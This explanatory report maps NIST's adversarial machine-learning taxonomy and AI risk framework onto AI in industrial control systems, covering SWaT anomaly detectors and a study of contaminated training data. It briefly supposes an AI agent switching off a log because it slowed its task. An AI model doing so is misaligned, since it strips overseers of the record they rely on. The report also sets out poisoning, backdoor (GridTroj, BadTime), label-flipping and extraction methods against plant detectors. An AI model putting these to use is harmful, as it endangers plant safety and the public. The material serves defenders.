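# NIST's AI risk management and adversarial machine learning taxonomies as references for securing AI in critical infrastructure

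## Industrial control systems and the places where AI is used in them

Critical infrastructure means the services a country cannot easily do without, such as electric power, drinking water, transport and chemical production. The companies and public bodies that run these services now use artificial intelligence (AI) close to machinery that can injure people. In the United States, people securing such systems soon come across two documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards institute. One is a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, and the other is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary scheme for deciding which AI risks matter and what to do about them. NIST wrote both for AI in general. Power stations and waterworks work quite differently from office networks, and how well the documents apply to them depends on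 how they work.

### From the sensor to the control room

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves, breakers and railway signals. The part of OT that runs an industrial process is the industrial control system (ICS). NIST's guide to OT security, whose current final edition dates from September 2023, describes these systems as collections of control loops. In each loop, a sensor measures a property of the process, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller, often a small, rugged computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC), compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and calculates a command. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, carries out the command. The water level changes, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats. Each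 cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, and one loop may supply the set point for another.

Operators monitor and control the loops through screens called human-machine interfaces, where they can change set points and controller settings. When the equipment is spread over a region, as with a pipeline or a power grid, a control centre polls the remote sites at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples) and sends them new set points. This arrangement is called supervisory control and data acquisition, or SCADA. A railway's SCADA system, for instance, can stop a train before it enters a flooded section of track.

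The control centre also keeps a historian, a database of the plant's past sensor readings and commands. Engineers use it to study trends and write reports. It is also the obvious source of training data for an AI model, so anyone who can write to it may be able to influence what the model learns.

Some dangerous processes have a safety instrumented system, which is separate from the main controls and usually has its own sensors and shut-off valves. Its only job is to bring the process to a safe state when a pressure or temperature crosses a limit, whatever the main controls are doing.

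### Safety first, and slow change

In ordinary information technology (IT), security staff worry most about the confidentiality and integrity of data. For OT, NIST puts safety first, then integrity and availability, then confidentiality. A security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable. For example, a login procedure that would be sensible on an office laptop can be a hazard on a control-room screen if it delays an operator in an emergency.

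Availability ranks so high because many processes run continuously and because infrastructures depend on one another. NIST gives the example of a grid operator that loses the microwave link carrying its SCADA traffic. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline and a substation loses power. The imbalance spreads through the grid and causes a blackout, which can disrupt refineries, water treatment and pipelines even though their own equipment works.

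Plants also run old equipment. OT components typically serve for 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office equipment. To install a patch, operators have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead, and both the vendor and the plant must test the new software first. Sometimes the plant must then revalidate the whole system. Many machines either run operating systems that no longer receive patches or lack the memory for encryption and error logging. A plant that adds a security product without the vendor's approval can lose its support contract.

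The draft fourth revision of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) came out in September and is open for comment until 30 November. It adds introductory material on water systems, freight rail, ships, and combining industrial devices with cloud computing. The cloud material reflects a long trend. OT was once isolated and ran on specialised hardware, but plants have gradually built it from standard computers and connected it to business networks, gaining remote access but losing much of that isolation.

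### What a model does with plant data

A conventional controller follows rules that an engineer wrote, while a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit the examples well enough. Inference is the use of the trained model on new data. Training and inference can happen years apart and in different places. For example, a vendor can train a model on its own premises and ship it inside a controller, where it only performs inference.

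The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies. The guidance repeatedly refers to three kinds of system: predictive models, large language models (LLMs) and AI agents. A predictive model turns measurements into a forecast or a classification, such as "this bearing will probably fail within a month". An LLM takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is software that makes decisions and takes actions by itself, and it often contains a language model. The guidance also recognises an older kind of automation that involves no learning, including ladder logic (the traditional way of programming a programmable logic controller, or PLC) and a class of safety instrumented systems.

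Large language models (LLMs) are not well suited to control loops. Their output usually involves some randomness, so the same question can get different answers, but some operational technology (OT) needs exactly the same response every time. LLMs can also produce false statements that sound plausible. CISA and its partners conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

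A predictive model trained on a plant's past data becomes less accurate when the plant changes, for example after a new pump is installed or the production schedule changes. CISA calls this drift. Retraining the model corrects it, but in a plant that schedules software changes weeks ahead and tests each one at length, a drifting model may stay in service for some time after people notice the problem. The same is presumably true of a model that an attacker has corrupted.

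### AI at each Purdue level

Engineers usually describe a plant's systems with the Purdue model, which divides them into layers numbered from 0 for the machinery to 5 for the business offices. CISA and its partners used the model to sort established and potential uses of AI by layer.

| Purdue level | What is there | Uses of AI given by CISA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models and for spotting significant deviations |
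| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA, operator screens and other supervision of one process or line | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Historians and other systems that serve a whole site | Forecasts of maintenance needs from historian data; recommendations to operators |
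| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows; combined analysis of OT and IT data to measure operations and detect threats |

Predictive models are used mostly at levels 0 to 3, and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. CISA presents this as a typical pattern. The table mixes current and possible uses and does not give the number of plants for either.

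The level number doesn't measure danger, and systems at high levels can still cause harm. A maintenance model at level 3 doesn't operate any valves, but people act on its advice. CISA gives a hypothetical example in which a company wants a model to detect failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance, and to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The risk the company identifies is replacing good parts too early. A missed failure would surely cost it more, and the model could miss one through ordinary error or because someone had altered its data.

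The layers are also not fully separate. Some OT vendors build AI into their devices, and this AI may need an internet connection, so a device at level 1 can depend on a computer far outside the plant. CISA and its partners prefer that the plant push data out to the AI system, so that the system has no standing connection back into the OT network.

Safety depends most on whether a model advises operators or influences control directly. An operator has a chance to notice when an advisory model's recommendation makes no sense. When a model influences control directly, a problem can grow before anyone in the control room notices it, so CISA recommends limiting active control by AI unless a human is in the loop.

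### Anomaly detectors and the SWaT testbed

Anomaly detectors appear at several levels of the table, and researchers have attacked them more than any other kind of plant model. An anomaly detector learns normal plant behaviour and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. In a common design, the model predicts each reading from the recent past and the other sensors. The detector raises an alarm when the error |x − x̂| between the actual reading x and the predicted reading x̂ exceeds a threshold that an engineer has chosen. For example, the tank level should rise if the inlet valve is open and the outlet pump is off, so a level that stays flat produces a large error.

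Such a detector can fail in two ways. A false positive is an alarm when nothing is wrong. A false negative is silence when something is. The false-negative rate is the share of real events that the detector misses:

false-negative rate = missed events ÷ (missed events + detected events)

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. According to CISA and its partners, operators need to know about both kinds of error and the ratio of false alarms to true ones. Suppose a detector checks a plant once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and wrongly flags one normal minute in a thousand. It will raise about 525 false alarms a year. If the plant also has five real faults that year, each lasting a minute, and the detector's false-negative rate is 20%, it will catch four of them. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred will then be real, even though the detector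 is right 99.9% of the time on normal data. Operators who face that ratio learn to ignore alarms or ask for a higher threshold, which lets an attacker do more without triggering an alarm.

To measure these rates, researchers need recordings of a plant under attack, and few utilities have any they would share. Much of the published work therefore relies on the Secure Water Treatment testbed, or SWaT, at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. SWaT is a small but real water treatment plant. PLCs control its six stages, from raw water intake through chemical dosing and filtration to reverse osmosis. Its best-known dataset covers eleven days and contains second-by-second values from 51 sensors and actuators. The plant ran normally for the first seven days. Over the last four, the researchers carried out about three dozen attacks, such as feeding a controller a false tank level so that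 it would let the tank overflow.

The usual experiment trains a detector on the days of normal operation and counts how many attacks it catches on the other days. SWaT is good for this because the water, pumps and controllers are real and researchers can compare results on the same data. But it is one small plant with one process, and the experimenters chose the attacks. They designed those attacks to target the plant, not to fool a machine-learning model, so a detector that catches every one may fail against an attacker who knows it is there. Researchers who study such attackers usually start from the SWaT recordings and alter them further.

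### Taxonomy, framework and catalogue

Security documents serve different purposes, and newcomers often expect one kind to do what only another can. A taxonomy names and classifies attacks. NIST's covers adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how models learn from data and of defences against them. NIST published the final edition, AI 100-2e2025, in March 2025. A risk framework organises decisions about who is responsible, which risks the organisation will accept and how it will carry out checks. NIST's framework for AI is the AI RMF, which defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be. A control catalogue is a list of safeguards to choose from. NIST's is SP 800-53, which an appendix to the OT guide adapts for plants.

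If a contractor secretly edits data in a plant's historian before the plant trains a new detector on it, an engineer can use NIST's taxonomy to recognise the edit as poisoning and look up related attacks. Under the AI RMF, managers should already have decided who is responsible for the detector and assessed how much harm a bad one could do. The security team can use the control catalogue to choose access controls and audit logs that might have stopped the contractor or exposed the edit. The guidance from CISA and its partners is separate advice, grouped under four principles, and recommends consulting frameworks such as the AI RMF.

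### Why some federal documents now say "super intelligence"

Recent federal documents use the term "super intelligence", or SI, where readers would expect "AI". An executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires federal agencies to use the new term in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The technology industry generally uses "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but the order sets no such threshold. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines SI as whatever the existing statute already covers under "artificial intelligence". A small classifier inside a valve controller can therefore count as super intelligence in a federal report. CISA and its partners had used the same statutory definition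 of AI in December 2025.

The law has not changed. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explained the day after the order that agencies need not rewrite existing regulations, contracts and other historical documents, though the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose new statutory language. The AI RMF and the 2025 taxonomy therefore keep their titles, while newer publications may say "super intelligence" instead. In October, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) listed "super intelligence" beside operational technology among technology risks. The changeover is uneven even on a single NIST web page, which now describes an "SI Program" but still has a heading that begins "Using AI" above a sentence that begins "Using SI". California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "AI".

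The abbreviation SI can also confuse people who work on plant security, because it was already the code in NIST's control catalogue for a family of safeguards called System and Information Integrity. NIST uses it that way throughout the appendix of the OT guide.

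## How the NIST taxonomy classifies an attack on a machine-learning system

Calling the contractor's secret edit of the historian "poisoning" gives only part of its classification. The current final edition of NIST's taxonomy is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the US and UK governments' AI institutes. It classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It also gives most attacks an identifier, such as NISTAML.013 (.013 for short) for data poisoning, so that readers can refer to them precisely.

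### The five axes

An AI system is either predictive, like an anomaly detector, or generative. Generative systems produce text, images or other content, and include large language models and the agents built on them. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that predictive systems still dominated industrial applications. Attackers can poison or extract models of both types. Prompt injection works only on generative systems, because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel and can treat data as instructions.

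The life cycle has two main stages, training and deployment. During training, an attacker may control some of the data, its labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm, and each of these allows some form of poisoning. After deployment, the attacker can alter the model's inputs (evasion) or study its outputs to learn about the model or its data. In a plant, the two stages alternate, and an attacker has another chance to poison a drifting detector each time it is retrained. With generative models, one company often pre-trains a large general model on data from the internet, and another fine-tunes it for a particular job. A utility that buys the resulting assistant may know little about either step.

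The taxonomy lists three possible attacker goals for predictive systems. An availability breakdown stops other people or processes from getting timely and reliable service from the model. An integrity violation makes the model fail at its intended job and give outputs that suit the attacker. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information, which can be the training data or the model's parameters. Security staff would usually call this a loss of confidentiality, but researchers in adversarial machine learning tend to use "privacy" for both kinds of leak. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the model's outputs.

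These terms describe the model rather than the plant. In NIST's OT guide, availability means roughly that the plant keeps running, but here it means that the model keeps producing useful outputs. A pumping station can run with a useless anomaly detector, at least until something goes wrong. The taxonomy's goals also do not include safety, which comes first in the OT guide.

The attacker's capabilities are what the attacker can read, change or query. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for predictive systems. The plant examples in this table are illustrations.

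| Capability | What the attacker can do | Example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Add or change training examples | Write to the historian |
| Label limit | Add or change examples, but not choose their labels | Cause odd readings that an engineer then labels |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Replace the model file on a site server |
| Source code control | Change the learning algorithm or a library it uses | Tamper with an open-source package that the vendor uses |
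| Testing data control | Change the inputs of a trained model | Falsify sensor readings on their way to the detector |
| Query access | Send inputs and see the outputs | Use an account on the vendor's cloud service |

The taxonomy lists "label limit" as a capability, although it is a restriction on the attacker. For generative systems, the taxonomy lists four capabilities. Training data control, model control and query access also appear in the table. The fourth, resource control, is the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read while it is running. A contractor who can edit a maintenance manual has resource control over any assistant that looks up answers in it.

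Most attacks need only one or two of these capabilities. A backdoor attack is unusual because it normally requires control of both training and testing data. The attacker uses the training data to make the model react to a hidden pattern, called a trigger, and must later add the trigger to live inputs.

The taxonomy classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the system's training data, its architecture (the way its parts are arranged) and its settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it queries. Gray-box attacks cover the cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to test how a system would hold up against the worst possible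 attacker.

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because the attacker needs only the interfaces that ordinary users have. This makes sense for a public cloud service but is less convincing for a detector deep inside a plant, which may have no public interface. The people who can reach the detector, such as contractors and the vendor's staff, may know quite a lot about it.

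The taxonomy classifies attacks the same way regardless of data type. The 2025 edition reviews attacks on images, text, audio, video, cybersecurity data and tabular data. It has no separate entry for sensor readings from industrial processes, though it briefly mentions plant detectors under poisoning. Researchers designed most known backdoor attacks for computer vision. A category in the taxonomy can therefore cover an attack on a plant's detector even if nobody has shown that the attack works on one.

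### Goals and identifiers

The index at the front of the 2025 edition groups the identifiers under five headings. These are the main ones:

| Heading | What happens | Main identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Availability (.01) | The model stops giving timely or useful results | .011 model poisoning; .013 data poisoning; .014 energy-latency attack |
| Integrity (.02) | The model gives wrong outputs that suit the attacker | .022 evasion; .023 backdoor poisoning; .024 targeted poisoning; .026 model poisoning |
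| Privacy (.03) | Information about the model or its data leaks | .031 model extraction; .032 reconstruction; .033 membership inference; .034 property inference; .035 prompt extraction; .038 data extraction |
| Misuse (.04) | A generative model produces what its owner has tried to block | .018 prompt injection |
| Supply chain (.05) | A supplier's model or component arrives already corrupted | .051 model poisoning |

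An energy-latency attack uses inputs that make a model use far more time and electricity than usual. On an office server this mostly raises costs, but a small model inside a controller with a cycle of a few milliseconds might miss its deadline.

Only the first four headings in the table are goals. "Supply chain" is a route of attack, and an attacker who corrupts a component may have any of those four goals.

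The middle digit of an identifier usually, but not always, matches its heading. For example, .022 and .023 are both integrity violations. Data poisoning has an availability number, .013, but the generative half of the index also lists it under integrity. Prompt injection has the same number, .018, under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse.

Model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model itself instead of feeding it bad data, has three numbers in the index. The number is .011 if the attacker wants to make the model useless, .026 if the attacker wants particular wrong outputs, and .051 if the model comes from a supplier already poisoned. The index sorts by goal or route first and by technique second, so the same technique can appear in several places.

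The distinction matters in federated learning, where several organisations train one shared model by sending updates to a central server while each keeps its own data. Suppose ten water utilities train a leak detector this way. An attacker could send bad updates that ruin the shared model for everyone (.011), but Vassilev and colleagues report that this usually requires control of a large percentage of the participants. An attacker who controls one utility might instead send an exaggerated update that teaches the model to overlook a certain kind of leak (.026). This second attack needs less access, and it is harder to notice because the detector still finds other leaks. If the utilities had bought a corrupted detector from a vendor (.051), they would need to check the vendor rather than one another.

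An identifier also leaves out much of what the five axes record. Evasion has a separate number for black-box attacks, .025, but poisoning has no such split. A reader who sees ".013" in an incident log therefore can't tell how much the attacker knew, and can't always tell whether the attacker controlled the labels. For a useful record, an operator should write down all five axes and treat the number as a cross-reference.

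The numbering is also inconsistent in places. The text uses .016 and .017 for availability attacks through indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads), but neither number is in the index. The index lists .037, "Training Data Attacks", under privacy, but the passage with that number is about poisoning. Since 3 June 2025, NIST's web record for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on page x, the first page of the index, with the correction left to a future update or revision.

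### Extracting a model, a prompt or data

The word "extraction" covers three different losses in the taxonomy.

Model extraction (.031) means learning a model's architecture or parameters, usually by sending it queries and studying the outputs. According to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, attackers cannot extract a perfect copy, so they aim for a substitute that performs about as well at the same task. They often use the substitute to prepare another attack. For example, someone who has copied a plant's anomaly detector can test false readings on the copy as often as necessary before sending any to the plant. On the fifth axis, having the copy moves the attacker from black-box towards white-box.

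In prompt extraction (.035), an attacker gets a language model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that developers usually place ahead of whatever the user types. For a control-room assistant, these instructions might name the databases it can search and the actions it must refuse. The owner may regard them as a trade secret, and they would also help anyone planning a prompt injection.

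Data extraction (.038) means getting a generative model to reproduce text it memorised in training or documents the application gave it while it was running. If a utility fine-tunes a model on its network drawings, for example, an outsider with query access might recover parts of them.

Data can leak from predictive models too, but the taxonomy uses other names for this. Reconstruction (.032) recovers training records. Membership inference (.033) reveals whether a particular record was in the training set, and property inference (.034) reveals something about the whole set, such as the proportion of records of a certain kind. A plant operator whose historian data leaks through an anomaly detector would therefore look under .032, not under "data extraction".

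The 2025 edition doesn't fully separate the three senses. Section .038 discusses training data, prompts and models together. It also describes researchers who used queries to recover part of the internal structure of commercial language models, but the generative half of the index has no entry for model extraction.

The three call for different defences. Differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much an attacker can learn about any one training record, protects against reconstruction and membership inference but gives no guarantee against copying the model. Depending on what happened, a plant might respond by retraining its detector, rewriting a prompt, or starting to treat its network drawings as public.

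### A mislabelled historian on all five axes

Suppose a water utility trains a detector on historian records labelled "normal" or "attack". The attack records come from exercises in which testers fed a controller a false tank level or pressure. A week before the utility retrains the detector, a contractor with write access to the historian relabels some of the attack records as normal.

Four of the axes are fairly easy to classify. The system is predictive. The attack takes place in the training stage, even if the detector has been in service for years, because retraining counts as training. The contractor's capability is control of the training data, including the labels, so the label limit does not apply. Nobody needs to alter the detector's inputs afterwards, since it will have learned that readings of this kind are normal. The contractor's knowledge is probably gray-box, because someone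 who can open the historian has seen the training data but may know nothing about the model's architecture. This attack, called label flipping, requires little knowledge anyway, and Vassilev and colleagues describe it as a simple black-box strategy.

The attacker's goal is harder to settle. If the contractor relabels only the records with false tank levels, so that one kind of attack will get through later, this most naturally counts as an integrity violation by targeted poisoning (.024). Label flipping works well for this when the attacker controls the labels. If the contractor relabels so many attack records that the detector becomes useless, it is an availability breakdown by data poisoning (.013), which may require poisoning a large percentage of the records.

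However, Vassilev and colleagues give an example from industrial control systems that does not fit this division. The attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensters while the plant is collecting data for retraining, and real attacks later go undetected. They classify this as .013, availability poisoning. Under their general definition, availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs, while targeted poisoning affects a small number of chosen ones. Poisoning that makes a detector miss one kind of attack but catch the rest seems to belong under .024, targeted poisoning, so two careful analysts could easily give the same incident different numbers.

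The number chosen could affect the investigation. According to the 2025 edition, availability poisoning usually shows up in ordinary accuracy measures, while targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. An engineer who files the incident under .013 might run the usual accuracy test, get a good score and conclude that the detector is fine. The score would be even less informative if the test records came from the same historian and had the same false labels.

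Small changes to the story lead to other numbers:

- If the contractor could add readings but an engineer chose the labels, it would be clean-label poisoning (.012).
- If the contractor planted a trigger in the records, so that the detector would stay silent whenever the same pattern appeared in live readings, it would be backdoor poisoning (.023).
- If the contractor left the data alone and tampered with the trained model, it would be model poisoning (.026).
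- If the contractor waited until after retraining and then falsified the live readings, it would be evasion (.022).

### What the taxonomy leaves out

If the contractor got into the historian with a stolen password, the password theft has no NISTAML number. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit how models learn from data and leave attacks on the surrounding computers to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. In a plant, an attack on a model will often depend on an attack on the computers around it, so a complete incident report would need both kinds of taxonomy.

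The taxonomy also excludes failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy caused by design and implementation flaws. An operator may see the same symptoms with or without an attacker. A detector may miss a false tank level because someone poisoned its training data, or because the plant installed a new pump and the model has drifted. The taxonomy covers only the first case, and the operator can't tell which case it is until someone has found the cause.

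AI agents have made this gap more noticeable. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary advice for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. If an agent at a utility switched off a log because the log was slowing down its task, that might be a control incident, but it would not be an attack under the 2025 taxonomy because no adversary directed it. If the agent did so because of an instruction hidden in an email, it would be indirect prompt injection (.015).

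The taxonomy also gives no advice on how much risk to accept. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the acceptable level depends too heavily on the particular use, and they say they "deliberately" leave aside how organisations should decide whether to develop or use AI in light of these attacks. An attack numbered .024 has the same number whether it targets a detector that guards a chlorine tank or a system that recommends films. The taxonomy has no scale of severity or likelihood, so an operator cannot use the numbers to decide which attack to deal with first.

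The list of attacks is also incomplete. The group set out to classify the most widely studied and currently effective attacks, from a literature that had grown by more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. An attack that doesn't match any identifier may be new or too obscure to have been included.

### From the 2019 draft to the 2026 draft

NIST published its first draft taxonomy, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), as IR 8269 in October 2019. It arranged the subject by attacks, defences and consequences. Tabassi worked at NIST and her four co-authors at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. NIST took comments until January 2020, but the document was still a draft in March 2023, when NIST replaced it with a new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), numbered AI 100-2.

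The final version of that edition came out on 4 January 2024, but its number, AI 100-2e2023, contains the earlier year, so people refer to it as either the 2023 or the 2024 edition.

The March 2025 edition, AI 100-2e2025, uses the five axes described above. The main changes NIST announced were a restructured section on generative AI and a new index of attacks and mitigations. The edition now presents defences alongside the attacks they are meant to stop, and organises its hierarchy by the type of model, the stage of the attack and the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues devote only two paragraphs to agents, and describe research on agent security as still in its early stages.

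NIST (2026) announced that the successor to the 2025 edition, a draft dated 9 November 2026, focuses on attacks on agents. NIST's catalogue lists the draft under Hamin (2026), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, but five of the six people who wrote the 2025 edition wrote it together. It is numbered SP 2400-102 E2026, and its abstract uses "SI systems" where the earlier one used "AI systems". The draft has two indexes, one for SI attacks in general and a new one for attacks on agents (NIST, 2026).

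NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December 2026. As of 2 December, NIST's *News & Updates* listed no later version, so the 2025 edition is still the latest final one. Anyone who uses NISTAML numbers in procedures or incident logs should record the edition with each number, because NIST has acknowledged one error in the 2025 index and may change more before the new edition is final.

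## Poisoning: corrupting the data or model a plant learns from

In most poisoning attacks, the attacker supplies some of the training examples and the operator unknowingly trains a model on them. For example, the contractor relabelled the water utility's attack records without touching the detector, and the utility then trained a faulty detector on the false labels.

### One optimisation inside another

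Researchers often write poisoning as a two-level optimisation:

choose P to maximise E(w*), where w* is the w that minimises Loss(D ∪ P, w)

D is the honest training data, P is the set of examples the attacker adds, and w stands for the model's parameters. The inner problem is ordinary training, in which the operator's algorithm finds the parameters w* that best fit all the data, including P. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses P so that the trained model makes a large error E on certain later inputs. The attacker can influence w* only through P.

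To solve this exactly, the attacker has to predict how each change in P will affect the trained model. Vassilev and colleagues note that such attacks may require full knowledge of the model and its training data. An attacker who knows less can design P against a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one.

An attacker poisoning an anomaly detector faces a further difficulty, because poison that causes alarms gives the attacker away. Suppose a crude detector learns only the average level of a tank, 50 cm, and raises an alarm when a reading differs from it by more than 10 cm. An attacker who wants a false reading of 80 cm to pass must raise the average to at least 70 cm. If the detector learned from 1,000 readings, that takes 2,000 extra readings of 80 cm. Every normal reading of 50 cm would then cause an alarm, and someone would surely investigate. No average lies within 10 cm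 of both 50 and 80, so nobody can make this detector accept the false reading without causing alarms on normal ones. A neural network has thousands of parameters instead of one, and can learn to accept both levels.

### Five kinds of poisoning

Availability poisoning ruins a model as a whole. In an early example from 2008, researchers filled spam messages with words from legitimate emails, and a filter trained on them began to block legitimate ones. In a plant, someone might mix so many fault recordings into a pump detector's "normal" archive that its alarms become useless.

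Targeted poisoning usually affects a few chosen inputs, but one version affects a whole group of inputs with something in common, such as every night-time reading from one pumping station. The attacker needs little knowledge of the model, but needs more poisoned examples for a larger group. Vassilev and colleagues cite an impossibility result that sets a mathematical limit on defences against this version.

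In a clean-label poisoning attack, a contractor might make a valve stick briefly during every scheduled test, so that an engineer labels the odd readings as routine maintenance in good faith. The detector then learns to ignore a sticking valve.

Researchers first showed backdoor poisoning in 2017 with image classifiers, using a small patch added to pictures as the trigger. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor attack on local electricity grids, whose operators plan around forecasts of the output of solar panels and other small generators. The attack, GridTroj, adds a trigger to some of the past readings in the training data and replaces the readings that followed with false ones. To choose the false readings, it finds the hours that matter most to the operating plan, searches past data for real patterns that would be harmful at those hours, and adjusts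 them slightly. In tests on three planning tasks, GridTroj disrupted operations more than existing methods did. A big forecasting error at an unimportant hour does little harm, so an accuracy score is a poor measure of how much harm a backdoor can do.

Model poisoning can corrupt a model without changing its training data, so an engineer who checked the data would find nothing wrong. For example, a vendor's employee could alter a valve-fault classifier before shipping it. One published attack manipulates only the random numbers used in training, to make the model less accurate on chosen classes.

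### Four routes into a plant's model

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) lists historian exports, archived sensor recordings, engineering workstations, alarm logs, operators' notes and automatic preprocessing as possible sources of a detector's training data. Poisoning the data through each source requires different access.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker can do |
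|---|---|---|
| Historian export | Write access to the historian, or to the exported file on an engineer's computer | Add, delete or change stored readings |
| Event labels | Permission to edit alarm logs, notes or the recorded times of an incident | Get attack periods filed as normal operation |
| Vendor model | Control of the vendor's training platform, data or finished model | Plant any kind of fault, including a backdoor |
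| Automatic retraining | Control of a sensor, or of its cable or radio link | Gradually shift what the detector treats as normal |

Labels can be wrong without an attacker tampering with them. Many plant detectors train only on normal data, so the only label that matters is the choice of which periods to include. If the clock in the incident log is ten minutes off, ten minutes of an attack can end up in the archive of normal data.

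*BadTime* (2025) describes how an attacker could plant a backdoor in a forecasting model through a vendor. A customer uploads its data and model architecture to an outside training service that the attacker controls. The attacker can change the data and the training procedure but not the architecture, which the customer can inspect. Later, the attacker activates the backdoor by tampering with a few sensors or smart meters. Blocking the attacker's access to all of the model's live inputs would therefore make the backdoor unusable.

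A utility that trains its own models can still end up with a poisoned one if its training data comes from outside. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) considers organisations that train private models on public or purchased data that an attacker has already poisoned. The attacker controls the dataset and doesn't need to know what kind of model the organisation will use.

### Eleven detectors on contaminated SWaT data

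In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far of what happens when attack records get into a plant detector's archive. They used the SWaT water-treatment recordings and 11 detectors that learned only from normal data. After cleaning, the main dataset had 449,919 records, each with 44 sensor and actuator values, and 12.14% of the records came from attacks.

They contaminated the training data in three ways. Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records to the normal data. Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record, on the theory that these look least suspicious. Feature noise adds small random errors to some normal records.

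The budgets were 1, 3, 5 and 10% of the clean training data. Injection adds records, so a budget of p contaminates a slightly smaller share of the final set, p ÷ (1 + p). For example, if a plant has 100 clean records and someone adds 10, the attack records are 10 of 110, or 9.09%. Feature noise alters existing records without adding any, so a 10% budget contaminates 10% of the final set.

Ozbek and colleagues left the validation and test data clean. They set each trained model's alarm threshold using the validation data, which included labelled attacks, and then measured the model's performance on the test data. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, which gave 33 clean runs and 396 contaminated ones.

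Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of attack records that the detector catches, or 1 minus the false-negative rate) with precision (the share of alarms that are real):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. On this dataset, a detector that raised an alarm at every record would score about 0.22.

| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Clean false-negative rate | Worst fall in F1 |
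|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error of a neural network in reconstructing 30 successive records | 0.881 | 20.3% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Density of training data nearby | 0.876 | 13.7% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detection (ABOD) | Angles to nearby training records | 0.874 | 20.1% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error of a neural network in reconstructing one record | 0.867 | 20.3% | 0.302 |
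| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 22.6% | 0.648 |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 29.2% | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Error in reconstructing a record from a few combined variables | 0.813 | 30.8% | 0.045 |
| Histogram-based score (HBOS) | How rare each separate value is | 0.771 | 34.3% | 0.007 |
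| Cluster-based LOF (CBLOF) | Distance to clusters of training data | 0.754 | 38.7% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits isolate the record | 0.733 | 41.6% | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant (MCD) | Distance from a centre that ignores outliers | 0.726 | 32.1% | 0.126 |

LOF, ABOD and KNN, the detectors that rely on nearby training records, did worst. Their lowest scores were between 0.20 and 0.22, no better than flagging every record as an attack. Even a 1% budget with random injection lowered LOF to 0.398, KNN to 0.335 and ABOD to 0.305. It also lowered the LSTM autoencoder, the best detector on clean data, to 0.440. All three neighbor-based detectors also missed more than about 70% of attack records in at least one setting.

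This is probably because these three detectors compare each new record with its closest matches in the training data. A single attack record in that data makes every similar attack resemble the training data. PCA, SVM, HBOS and isolation forest summarise the data more broadly, so a few bad records have little effect on them.

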